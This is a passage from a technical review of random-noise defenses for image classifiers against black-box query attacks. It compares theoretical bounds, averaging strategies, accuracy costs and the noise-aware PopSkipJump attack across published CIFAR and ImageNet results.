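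The noise also hurts attacks that store the best margin seen so far, because the stored margin may be low only by chance. If an attacker tries 100 changes that make no real difference, the lowest of the 100 readings will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.10, below the true margin. After that, the attacker rejects real improvements smaller than 0.10 unless noise also lowers their readings, and the search stalls. Byun and colleagues saw signs of stalling with SimBA, a random search that tries steps in fixed directions. After up to 20,000 queries per ImageNet image, SimBA's total change to each image had an average $\ell_2$ norm of 4.02 against the undefended model, but only 0.57 with noise of 0.01.

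### The ratio of noise to step

The attacker chooses the step $\mu$ and the provider chooses the noise $\nu$. Qin and colleagues argue that the ratio $\nu/\mu$ determines how well the defense works. Their main theorem concerns an attacker who estimates gradients as above and takes $Q+1$ steps. It assumes that the margin never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$\frac{1}{Q+1}\sum_{t=0}^{Q}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_{\mu,\nu}(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,L^{5/2}R^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{(Q+1)\,\kappa}}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right).$$

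The left side is the average squared steepness of the margin at the points the attacker visits, after smoothing by both sides' noise. When it is close to zero, the attacker has reached places where small changes no longer help. On the right, $d$ is the number of values in the image, $R$ is the perturbation budget in the $\ell_2$ norm, and $\kappa$ is the error that the attacker accepts from using steps of nonzero length. If the attacker wants the left side to be at most $\delta$, squaring the right side and solving for the number of steps gives

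$$Q+1 \;\ge\; \frac{4L^5Rd^3}{\kappa\,\delta^2}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+0.707\right)^2.$$

The noise appears only in the last factor of the bound on the number of queries, which is $0.707^2 = 0.5$ without noise. At $\nu = \mu$ the factor is about 2.91, so the bound rises 5.8-fold, and at $\nu = 10\mu$ the bound rises about 229-fold. Noise much smaller than the attacker's step barely changes the bound.

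The theorem concerns flat places, and a flat place need not be an adversarial example. The attack could also succeed long before the margin flattens out. For random search, Qin and colleagues prove a separate bound on the probability that noise reverses the sign of a comparison:

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \frac{2L\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}.$$

Here $h$ is the true change in the margin. They argue that, for small steps, $|h|$ grows with the step size, so this bound also depends on $\nu/\mu$.

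### Why an upper bound falls short of a guarantee

Both results give upper bounds on the attacker's error. Fu and colleagues objected in 2026 that "lower bounds were needed, but only upper bounds were obtained". They also consider the smoothness assumptions too restrictive for real networks. Their point about bounds is correct. The theorem guarantees that a certain number of queries is enough for the attacker, and noise raises that number, but a real attack may need fewer. A provider needs a lower bound on the mistakes that any attack of a given type makes, or on the queries such an attack needs.

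The bound on wrong signs is especially weak. With noise of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image, $2\nu\sqrt d$ is about 1.11. A step of length $s$ changes the margin by at most $Ls$, so the bound is at least $1.11/s$, which exceeds 100% for every step shorter than 1.11. The first squares of Square Attack are 7 pixels wide and move the image by at most 1.21, and the squares soon shrink. For nearly every step of the attack, the bound therefore does not limit the error rate.

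One can calculate the actual error in the simplest case, a margin that falls along a straight slope. The attacker's step then changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation proportional to $\mu$, and the two noise draws add an error with standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt2\,\nu$. Both are multiplied by the steepness of the slope, which cancels. The share of wrong keep-or-discard decisions is

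$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu}\right),$$

and the number of directions that a gradient estimate needs for the same accuracy grows by a factor of about $1+2(\nu/\mu)^2$.

| Noise-to-step ratio $\nu/\mu$ | Growth of Qin and colleagues' query bound | Actual growth for a gradient estimate on a straight slope | Wrong decisions in random search on a straight slope |
|---|---|---|---|
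| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.02 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 229 | 201 | 48% |

In this case the growth predicted by the bound is never more than twice the actual growth, which supports the claim that the ratio matters. But if the margin really were straight, the attacker could take very long steps with no downside and make the ratio as small as desired. A lower bound that holds for every step size therefore has to show that real margins curve enough to make long steps misleading. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of wrong decisions for their own defense, which alters scores, and their bound also weakens as the attacker's step grows.

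### The attacker's reply: longer steps

Qin and colleagues tested larger steps. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, the NES attack almost never failed when $\nu$ and $\mu$ were both 0.01. They criticize earlier work, including a paper by Byun, Go and Kim, for overestimating how well small noise defends a model by ignoring that attackers can take larger steps. Byun and colleagues do discuss larger steps, but they dismiss them because they also make the gradient estimate less accurate.

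Longer steps do have a price, as the earlier figures for NES on ImageNet showed. The same change in $\mu$, from 0.01 to 0.05, raised the failure rate of Bandit, another gradient-estimating attack, from 5.0% to 25.7%. For Square Attack, Qin and colleagues use $\mu$ for the size of the square, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries. They found that attacks become much worse above about 0.01 for gradient estimators and 0.3 for Square Attack. The provider's best reply is therefore noise larger than the longest step the attacker can afford. Against NES this means noise above 0.01, and Qin and colleagues use 0.02 for an ordinary model. (The two meanings of $\mu$ are on different scales, so $\nu/\mu$ for Square Attack can't be compared with $\nu/\mu$ for NES.)

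### The arithmetic of averaging

An attacker can also send each image several times and average the answers. Suppose the noise gives each reading of the margin a standard deviation of 0.02, and two images truly differ by 0.002. With $M$ repeats at each image, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

$$0.02\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}.$$

With $M = 200$, the standard deviation of the error is 0.002, the same as the true difference. A normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction 16% of the time, so the attacker gets the right sign 84% of the time with 400 queries.

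| Repeats at each image | Chance of the right sign, true difference 0.002 | Chance of the right sign, true difference 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 76% |
| 10 | 59% | 98.7% |
| 50 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 800 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many repeats. An attacker who stores the average for the current image only has to query the new one, but at 200 repeats per trial, a budget of 10,000 queries allows only about 50 trials. Averaging is therefore practical early in an attack, when changes are large, but requires a very large number of queries at the end.

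Repeating queries is a poor use of the query budget when estimating gradients. On a straight slope, with a fixed total number of queries and each query sent $M$ times, the squared error of the estimate is proportional to $M + 2(\nu/\mu)^2$, which is smallest at $M=1$. Querying a new direction averages out noise as a repeat does, but also adds information about the gradient. Random search may benefit more from repeats, because averaging makes it less likely that one lucky reading will block the search.

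Qin and colleagues tested seven attacks with 1, 5 and 10 repeats against noise of 0.02. Each attack had 10,000 queries in total, so more repeats meant fewer steps. The table shows how often each attack failed.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1 / 5 / 10 repeats | ImageNet: 1 / 5 / 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| NES (gradient estimate) | 48.4% / 45.2% / 44.3% | 76.2% / 77.5% / 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD (gradient estimate) | 49.3% / 44.8% / 42.1% | 82.5% / 84.2% / 86.1% |
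| Bandit (gradient estimate) | 69.6% / 58.2% / 54.3% | 60.4% / 52.3% / 49.0% |
| Square Attack (search) | 30.1% / 16.2% / 12.1% | 35.3% / 20.0% / 17.1% |
| SignHunter (search) | 36.7% / 22.4% / 19.1% | 53.2% / 45.6% / 43.1% |
| SimBA (search) | 65.0% / 46.7% / 39.6% | 89.1% / 87.8% / 86.9% |
| ECO (search) | 72.0% / 76.1% / 79.3% | 66.6% / 67.8% / 69.2% |

Square Attack benefited most from repeats in relative terms. On CIFAR-10, ten repeats cut its failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%, with most of the gain coming from the first five. NES and ZO-signSGD got worse on ImageNet, as expected from the calculation. But the results don't divide cleanly between attacks that estimate gradients and attacks that search, since Bandit improved and ECO got worse on both datasets.

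With ten repeats and a budget ten times as large, NES failed on 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 48.4%, but its successful attacks needed an average of 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. On ImageNet the failure rate fell only from 76.2% to 69.1%. Byun and colleagues found even less benefit on ImageNet. With up to 200,000 queries per image, using ten repeats raised the success rate of a variant of SimBA from 10.4% to 11.2% and lowered Bandit's from 16.4% to 9.2%. They didn't test Square Attack, so their results are little evidence about the attack that averaging helped most.

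Later measurements complicate the case for averaging, even with Square Attack. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed the attack 1,000 rounds against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images. With noise of 0.01, it succeeded on 56.8% of images using one query per round and 82.7% using ten. In a separate run on other CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded on 89.8% using 10,000 queries and no repeats. With noise of 0.02, the corresponding figures were 57.0%, 74.2% and 79.0%. In their setup, an attacker with 10,000 queries did better by making more attempts than by repeating each one, whereas the opposite was true in Qin and colleagues' setup.

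### What averaging recovers

If the service added noise to the scores after running the model, the average of many answers would approach the original scores. Averaging over input noise gives something else, because the model processes a different picture each time. The average approaches

$$f_\nu(x) = \mathbb{E}_v\,[f(x+\nu v)],$$

a smoothed model whose score at $x$ is the mean of the original scores in a small cloud around $x$.

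Byun and colleagues use the sum of the squares of all $d$ values in an image to show how a function's average output under noise can differ from its output on the clean input. For an all-zero image the sum is 0. After noise of size $\nu$ is added, each squared value averages $\nu^2$, so the mean is $d\nu^2$. For a 224 by 224 color image and $\nu=0.01$, this is $150{,}528 \times 0.0001$, or about 15, and repeating the query does not bring the average closer to 0. Their other example is the ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. At an input of 0 it returns 0, but noise of size 0.01 makes half the inputs positive and raises the average output to about 0.004. The upward and downward errors cancel only where the function is linear over the whole range of the noise.

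A second theorem by Qin and colleagues covers averaging. One part of their bound on the attacker's error contains $\nu^2/(\mu^2M)$ and vanishes as the number of repeats $M$ grows. Another part approaches a multiple of

$$\frac{\nu^4}{\mu^2}\,d^3$$

and stays there. It is also multiplied by the cube of a constant that limits how sharply the margin curves, so on a straight slope it would disappear. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect on the defense, especially when $\nu/\mu$ is large. This is again an upper bound.

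The leftover gap protects the provider less than it may seem to, because the attacker has to fool the running service, which adds noise to every image. If the smoothed model gives the fox a clearly higher score than the cat, the service will usually answer "fox", so the averaged scores describe the attacker's real target better than the original scores would. The gap would matter to an attacker who wanted to fool a copy of the model running without noise. Smoothing can still make the attack harder if it changes the margin so that fewer adversarial examples remain within the budget, but the provider then benefits from a more robust model rather than from confusing the attacker.

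The provider could average too, by classifying several noisy copies of each image and returning the majority label or the mean score. This would recover some accuracy, and methods that certify robustness work this way with much larger noise, at least 0.25. Qin and colleagues point out that it multiplies the computation and helps the attacker estimate the gradient more accurately. The provider would be running the repeats that the attacker would otherwise have to send as separate queries.

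### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Random Noise Defense draws new noise for every query, including exact repeats. A provider could instead compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same noise and the same answer. Repeating a query would then give the attacker no new information, so the averaging attack above would fail.

Fixed noise stops only attackers who repeat images exactly. An attacker can get around it by changing one colour value of one pixel by one step out of 255. The picture is practically the same to the model, but the service computes entirely new noise for it. A few hundred such near-copies work as well as a few hundred exact repeats would if the noise were not fixed.

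The provider might then give all near-copies the same noise, for example by computing it from a coarsely rounded version of the image. This would weaken the defense against ordinary attacks. When the two images in a comparison share the same noise $v$, the attacker measures

$$m(x+\mu u+\nu v)-m(x+\nu v),$$

which is the true effect of the step on an image shifted by $\nu v$. On a straight slope the shift cancels completely. So the noise must differ between neighbouring images to spoil the attacker's comparisons, and if it differs between neighbours, the attacker can average over neighbours.

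Fixed noise gives ordinary users consistent results. A customer who submits the same photograph twice gets the same scores, while fresh noise may put it above a threshold one time and below it the next. But fixed noise also makes errors repeat, so an adversarial example that fools the service once will fool it every time the same file is submitted. With fresh noise, a borderline example works only on some attempts, which hinders an attacker who needs it to work on the first try but hardly matters to one who can resubmit it.

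### What noise costs ordinary users

The next table shows how much clean accuracy the noise costs on several networks.

| Network and images | Source | No noise | $\nu=0.01$ | $\nu=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Byun and colleagues | 91.3% | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | Qin and colleagues | 96.6% | not given | 93.6% |
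| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Byun and colleagues | 76.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Qin and colleagues | 74.9% | not given | 73.0% |

On the WideResNet, losing three points of accuracy nearly doubles the errors, from 3.4% of images to 6.4%. Doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 more than doubled the accuracy loss on every network for which the table gives both figures. Byun and colleagues also tried multiplying the noise of each query by a random factor between 0 and 1. On ResNet-20, one version recovered most of the lost accuracy at a noise setting of 0.01 (91.2%), but it also halved the average noise.

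Noise also changes the scores. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Dashtbani and colleagues measured the distance between the scores returned with and without noise. The average was 0.033 for noise of 0.01 and 0.087 for noise of 0.02, small compared with the largest possible distance of 1.414. But the largest distances measured were 1.354 and 1.413, on images where the model gave almost all the probability to one class without noise and to another with it. Noise of 0.01 raised the calibration error only from 0.027 to 0.030, much less than the rise at 0.02 described earlier.

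### Training the model to tolerate noise

Larger noise protects better but reduces accuracy more. Qin and colleagues ease this tradeoff by fine-tuning the model on images with added Gaussian noise. The model learns to classify noisy images, so the provider can use noise of 0.05 instead of 0.02. They also combine noise of 0.05 with adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly by training it on them.

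For this comparison they gave the attacker more freedom. They tuned the step size for each attack, tried 1, 5 and 10 repeats, and reported the setting that worked best for the attacker. The last three columns show how often each attack failed.

| Images | Model and noise | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary model, no noise | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
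| | Ordinary model, noise 0.02 | 93.6% | 5.0% | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| | Fine-tuned on noise, noise 0.05 | 92.4% | 51.6% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| | Adversarially trained, no noise | 89.5% | 80.7% | 62.3% | 49.9% |
| | Adversarially trained, noise 0.05 | 87.4% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary model, no noise | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| | Ordinary model, noise 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
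| | Fine-tuned on noise, noise 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| | Adversarially trained, no noise | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| | Adversarially trained, noise 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise alone is a weak defense against a tuned Square Attack, which still succeeded on almost nine out of ten images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning more than tripled the attack's failure rate and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.2 points. On ImageNet, it raised the failure rate by only 4.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

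Fine-tuning a model to tolerate noise has two opposing effects on an attack. The model returns steadier scores, which makes the attacker's measurements more precise, but its margin also changes less in response to the attacker's steps. On a straight slope these effects cancel, leaving only the ratio $\nu/\mu$. They cancel less well when the attacker's changes look different from Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise may leave a model almost as sensitive to solid squares as before, which would explain why it weakened NES, whose steps are Gaussian, more than Square Attack on both datasets.

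Adding noise to an adversarially trained model raised Square Attack's failure rate by about 23 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by 2.1 and 3.5 points respectively. Most of the total accuracy loss comes from the adversarial training, which had already lowered ImageNet accuracy by 13 points, so a provider who won't accept that loss can't get this protection.

Noise also does less against attackers who use surrogate models. Byun and colleagues tested one such method, Subspace Attack. On an undefended ImageNet model it succeeded on every image within 20,000 queries, and noise of 0.01 reduced the success rate only to 61.2%. Adding adversarial training lowered the rate to 42.4%, or 16.4% excluding images that the defended model already got wrong before the attack.

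### Why later papers report different protection

Several papers have since used Random Noise Defense as a baseline, and their results for the same attack vary widely. The next table shows success rates for Square Attack with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of 0.05. Higher rates mean less protection.

| Source | Network and images | Noise | Query budget | Success without noise | Success with noise |
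|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 98% | 88.4% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100% | 76.0% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100% | 55.1% |
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100% | 89.9% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100% | 75.5% |
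| Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.01 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 83.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.01 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 53.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.02 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 46.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 0.02 | 2,500 | 84.9% | 27.0% |

Qin and colleagues report attack success rates 12 to 14 points higher than Dashtbani and colleagues do, and tuning probably explains much of the difference. Both used the same type of network, noise and budget, but Qin and colleagues picked the best step size and number of repeats for the attacker. Tuning matters even more for NES. With a fixed step of 0.001 and no repeats, it failed on 76.2% of ImageNet images against noise of 0.02. After tuning, it failed on 24.5%, although the two tests may have used different networks. The tuned figures are the better guide for a provider, since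 attackers can tune their attacks.

The network also makes a large difference. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the same noise left WideResNet-28 open to attack on 76.0% of images and VGG-16 on only 55.1%. MaxViT-T, a newer design that combines convolution with the attention layers of transformers, resists Square Attack better than the others even without noise, so its low figure is partly due to the network itself.

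Noise should work better as a defense when the attacker has fewer queries, because it mainly slows the attack. The two runs by Dashtbani and colleagues on ResNet-18 fit this, with 56.8% success after 1,000 queries and 89.8% after 10,000. But query budget doesn't explain all the differences between studies. Javeri and colleagues broke 83.5% of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries each, while Fu and colleagues broke 53.6% with 2,500 against the same noise on a related network. On CIFAR-10, Javeri and colleagues reached 80.5% after 1,000 queries against a ResNet-18, while Dashtbani and colleagues measured 56.8% with the same type of network, budget and noise. The remaining differences must come from the trained weights, the choice of images or the attack's other settings.

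Fu and colleagues tried four versions of Square Attack, but none averaged repeated queries, so their figures may understate what an attacker could do. Their success rates also include images that the model gets wrong because of the noise alone, 4.2% on WideResNet-50 with noise of 0.02. Successes are harder to count when answers are random, because an image close to the decision boundary may get the wrong label on one query and the right label on the next. The success rate therefore depends on whether one wrong label counts as a success or the image has to be misclassified again.

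## A label-only attack designed for random answers

Random noise also changes some of the labels a service returns, and HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that works along the decision boundary, performs poorly when labels are wrong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they replaced 5% of a network's answers with another digit chosen at random, HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022. Sending every query three times and taking the majority label only partly reversed the increase. The median perturbation stayed at 0.006 for PopSkipJump, the attack they designed for services that randomize their answers.

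The table shows the median perturbation, with the median number of queries per image in brackets. The distances are rescaled $\ell_2$ norms, so only their ratios matter here.

| Labels replaced at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
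| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

The older Boundary Attack fared worse. With 5% of labels replaced, its median perturbation grew about 34-fold, and majority voting made almost no difference.

### Why a few wrong labels do so much damage

Each round of HopSkipJump starts with a binary search between an altered picture that the model calls a fox and the original photograph of a cat. Put the fox picture at position 0 and the original at position 1, and suppose the label changes at 0.4. The attacker first queries position 0.5, where the true answer is "cat". If the service wrongly answers "fox", the attacker searches between 0.5 and 1, gets "cat" every time, and ends at 0.5, on the cat side of the boundary. If the first answer is correct but the next one, at 0.25, is wrong, the search ends at 0.25, well inside the fox region. In both cases nearly all the nudges that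 follow return the same label, so the attacker wastes those queries. A mistake late in the search moves the endpoint only slightly, because the remaining interval is short.

A search on an MNIST picture takes about 15 queries. If 5% of answers are wrong, 54% of searches contain at least one mistake, or about 17 of the 32 in a full attack. Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to 0.7%, but about three searches still go wrong. If 10% of answers are wrong, about 11 searches still go wrong after voting. Three votes are therefore not enough, although these figures are somewhat too high for the MNIST test. In that test, when the defense replaced the label of a digit the model had already misread, the new label was correct only one time in nine.

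### The chance of a label as an S-shaped curve

PopSkipJump gives up the idea of a sharp switch from one label to the other. It assumes that the probability of getting the correct label at position $\lambda$ on the line is

$$P(\lambda)=e+(1-2e)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-4s(\lambda-\lambda_0))}.$$

The curve rises in an S shape from $e$ to $1-e$. Both outcomes are equally likely at the crossing point $\lambda_0$, $s$ sets how steeply the curve rises there, and $e$ is the chance that the service gives a wrong answer even far from the boundary. With $\lambda_0=0.4$, $s=10$ and $e=0$, the service answers "cat" 50% of the time at 0.4, 88% at 0.45 and 98% at 0.5. An undefended model has an infinitely steep curve with $e=0$.

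The two kinds of randomness affect different parts of the curve. Replacing labels at random raises $e$ and makes answers unreliable everywhere. Noise in the input mostly lowers $s$, because a small change to a picture changes its label only near the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the true probabilities along search lines and found this shape for almost every image they checked, although the curves on CIFAR-10 were closer to a step.

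### Choosing each query by what it can reveal

The attacker starts with a table of possible curves, all equally likely. For MNIST the table contains 101 crossing points, 31 values of steepness and two values of $e$. The search then repeats four steps.

1. For each position on the line, calculate how much the answer would be expected to narrow down the curve. This quantity is the mutual information between the answer and the curve.
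2. Query the position with the highest value.
3. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of curves that fit the answer and lower the others.
4. After every ten queries, calculate how many nudges the next stage will need. Stop when the last ten queries changed that number by ten or fewer.

Suppose the attacker only wants to know which half of the line contains the boundary, and answers are wrong 5% of the time. One answer makes one half 95% likely. A second answer raises that to 99.7% if it agrees and returns it to 50% if it disagrees. Ordinary binary search would discard half the line after the first answer. When answers are never wrong, the most informative query is the midpoint, and the method becomes ordinary binary search.

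Mathematicians have studied how cheap such a search can be. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that locating one of $n$ positions with a failure probability of at most $\delta$ takes, for large $n$, at least about

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{I(e)}+\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{(1-2e)\log\frac{1-e}{e}}$$

queries on average, where $I(e)=1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the information in one answer, in bits. Fifteen error-free answers can distinguish 32,768 positions. With 5% errors and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 24 queries. Majority voting would need seven votes on each of the 15 questions, or 105 queries.

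The formula assumes the same error rate everywhere, but near a blurred boundary the answers are close to coin tosses. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers searches in which the probability only rises or only falls along the line, as it does on the S-shaped curve. There too, repeating every question equally often uses more queries than necessary.

Saving queries in the search has a limited effect on the total, because the nudges use most of the queries. At the highest noise levels in the PopSkipJump tests, the nudges used at least 100 times as many queries as the searches.

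### How many nudges make up for the noise

After the search, the attacker estimates the boundary's direction from $n$ random nudges, as in HopSkipJump. One can measure the quality of the estimate by $C$, the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction. A perfect estimate has $C=1$ and a useless one has $C=0$. For a picture with $d$ values, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive

$$C\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{d-1}{n\alpha^2}}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\alpha^2}.$$

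Here $\alpha$ measures how much each answer reveals. It is the average of the answer, counted as $+1$ or $-1$, times the nudge's component along the true direction, with that component scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In each round, PopSkipJump calculates the $C$ that HopSkipJump would reach against an undefended model with its usual number of nudges. It then puts the estimated noise into the second formula to find how many nudges give the same $C$.

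The effect of symmetric label flips, in which each side's label turns into the other's with probability $e$, is easy to calculate. A correct answer contributes its nudge with the right sign and a flipped one with the wrong sign, so the average signal shrinks by the factor $(1-e)-e=1-2e$. At a sharp boundary,

$$\alpha=(1-2e)\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,(1-2e).$$

The error in all other directions stays the same size because those contributions already have random signs. The number of nudges needed to reach a given $C$ therefore grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$. On a 28-by-28 MNIST picture ($d=784$), HopSkipJump's first 100 nudges give $C\approx0.27$ without flips. Reaching the same $C$ takes about 123 nudges with 5% flips, 156 with 10% and 400 with 25%.

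The next table compares this with majority voting. Sending each nudge three times lowers the error rate but uses three queries per direction. All figures are calculated from the formula.

| Flip rate | Cost with fresh nudges | Cost with a majority of three per nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 3.09 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 3.37 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 | 34 |

Fresh nudges are cheaper at every flip rate, for the same reason that fresh directions beat repeated scores in a gradient estimate.

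Flipping labels is a poor trade-off for the provider. With 10% flips, one ordinary answer in ten is wrong, and the attacker needs 56% more queries. A customer who sends each query three times to reduce the error to about 3% uses 200% more queries. A flip rate of 25% quadruples the number of queries the attacker needs but lowers the accuracy of a 95% accurate model to about 71%.

In the MNIST test, PopSkipJump's total number of queries rose by 25% when 5% of labels were replaced and by 26% when 10% were. Two details probably explain why the second increase is smaller than the formula's 56%. The attack's table allowed only two flip rates, equivalent to 0 and 10%, so its estimates were coarse. The replacements were also not symmetric, because replacing a misread digit's label rarely made it correct. When the formula accounts for this asymmetry, it gives 27% for 10% replaced labels.

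The exact number of nudges per round may not matter much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on an undefended model with up to five times the usual number of nudges. Each round made more progress, but the result for a given total number of queries was about the same. They conclude that the formula is "not essential" to PopSkipJump's success.

### Longer nudges

Another change probably contributed more. The length of HopSkipJump's nudges is $1/d$ times the current distance to the original, or 0.13% of that distance on MNIST. When input noise blurs the boundary, nudges this short stay inside the blurred band, where the service answers almost at random on both sides of the boundary. If the band is much wider than the nudges, $\alpha$ is proportional to their length, and the number of nudges needed is inversely proportional to the square of their length.

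PopSkipJump's nudges are 28% of the current distance on MNIST and 18.5% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they are about 220 times as long as HopSkipJump's, which can cut the number of nudges needed by a factor of up to 48,000. The attacker cannot lengthen them indefinitely, because the boundary has to be roughly flat over the length of a nudge. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump worked about equally well on undefended networks over a wide range of lengths, so they chose one of the longest for PopSkipJump.

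They also measured how many queries HopSkipJump needs to match PopSkipJump if it repeats every query and takes the majority label. The model in this test drew its label at random according to its confidence scores. With the original short nudges, HopSkipJump needed several orders of magnitude more queries, even at low noise. Longer nudges removed much of the difference, but PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

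### Tests on randomized defenses

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST and a DenseNet-121, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with 500 images for each. Besides the model that draws its label at random, they tested three randomized defenses:

- Gaussian noise added to each input.
- Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units for each query.
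- Random cropping, which cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it to the original size.

After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median perturbation was almost the same for every defense and noise level, and about equal to HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. HopSkipJump failed at low noise. On 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, PopSkipJump with randomly drawn labels found perturbations about as small as those from attacks that use the network's true gradients, even though those attacks faced no noise.

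At low noise, the attack needed close to the same number of queries as HopSkipJump, but at high noise it could take a million per image, nearly 80 times as many as HopSkipJump used on the undefended MNIST network. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the cost per image would rise from about $31 to $2,400.

### Whether the defenses add any robustness

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the randomized defenses "offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks". This conclusion concerns the distance to the decision boundary, which noise barely moves and an attacker who makes enough queries can still find. They add that whether such attacks are feasible depends greatly on the noise level, because noise can increase the number of queries needed by orders of magnitude. Their evidence comes from two small-image datasets with ten classes each, and their attacker had no fixed query budget.

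Their distance measure also uses information that an attacker lacks. After each attack, they used the model's true probabilities to find where the line from the original crosses the boundary, and measured the distance to that point. At the boundary, the two leading labels are equally likely, so a picture there fools the service only about half the time. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if the picture fools the model on most attempts, which would require going slightly past the boundary.

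An attacker who can resubmit the picture can skip that step, because a picture that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five submissions. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a deployed defense less secure than a deterministic version of it.

Some later defenses have still been tested with attacks that cannot handle noise. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) added random noise inside a text classifier and tested it against a label-only attack. As the noise grew, the attack found fewer texts that fooled the model consistently, because it often stopped at a text that had worked under a single draw of noise. Like HopSkipJump's failure on MNIST, this result reveals little about an attacker who expects random answers,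 because the attack had no way to estimate noise.

By 2026, some defense designers had concluded that randomizing each query doesn't work. *ADS-C* (2026), a defense against model copying, always returns the same answer for the same input, on the grounds that repeated queries would otherwise recover the clean signal. This is true of random label flips, where enough votes recover the original label. With input noise, the votes instead approach the output of a smoothed version of the model, as averaged scores do.

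In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) used a fixed number of queries to test the question that the conclusion about robustness leaves open. They chose PopSkipJump because it was the only label-only attack they reviewed that was designed for random answers. They allowed it 20,000 queries and an $\ell_2$ perturbation budget of 3 per CIFAR image, and 40,000 queries and a budget of 21 per ImageNet image. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column shows how many images the attack failed to break, out of 100 that the undefended model classified correctly.

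| Images and network | Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | None (two runs) | 95% | 47% and 41% |
| | Input noise 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| | Input noise 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| | Input noise 0.1 | 36% | 33% |
| | Crop to 29 of 32 pixels | 91% | 37% |
| | Crop to 22 pixels | 67% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | None (two runs) | 60% | 15% and 17% |
| | Input noise 0.02 | 58% | 26% |
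| | Input noise 0.05 | 46% | 46% |
| | Crop to 29 pixels | 53% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | None | 81% | 97% |
| | Input noise 0.02 | 80% | 97% |
| | Input noise 0.05 | 76% | 91% |

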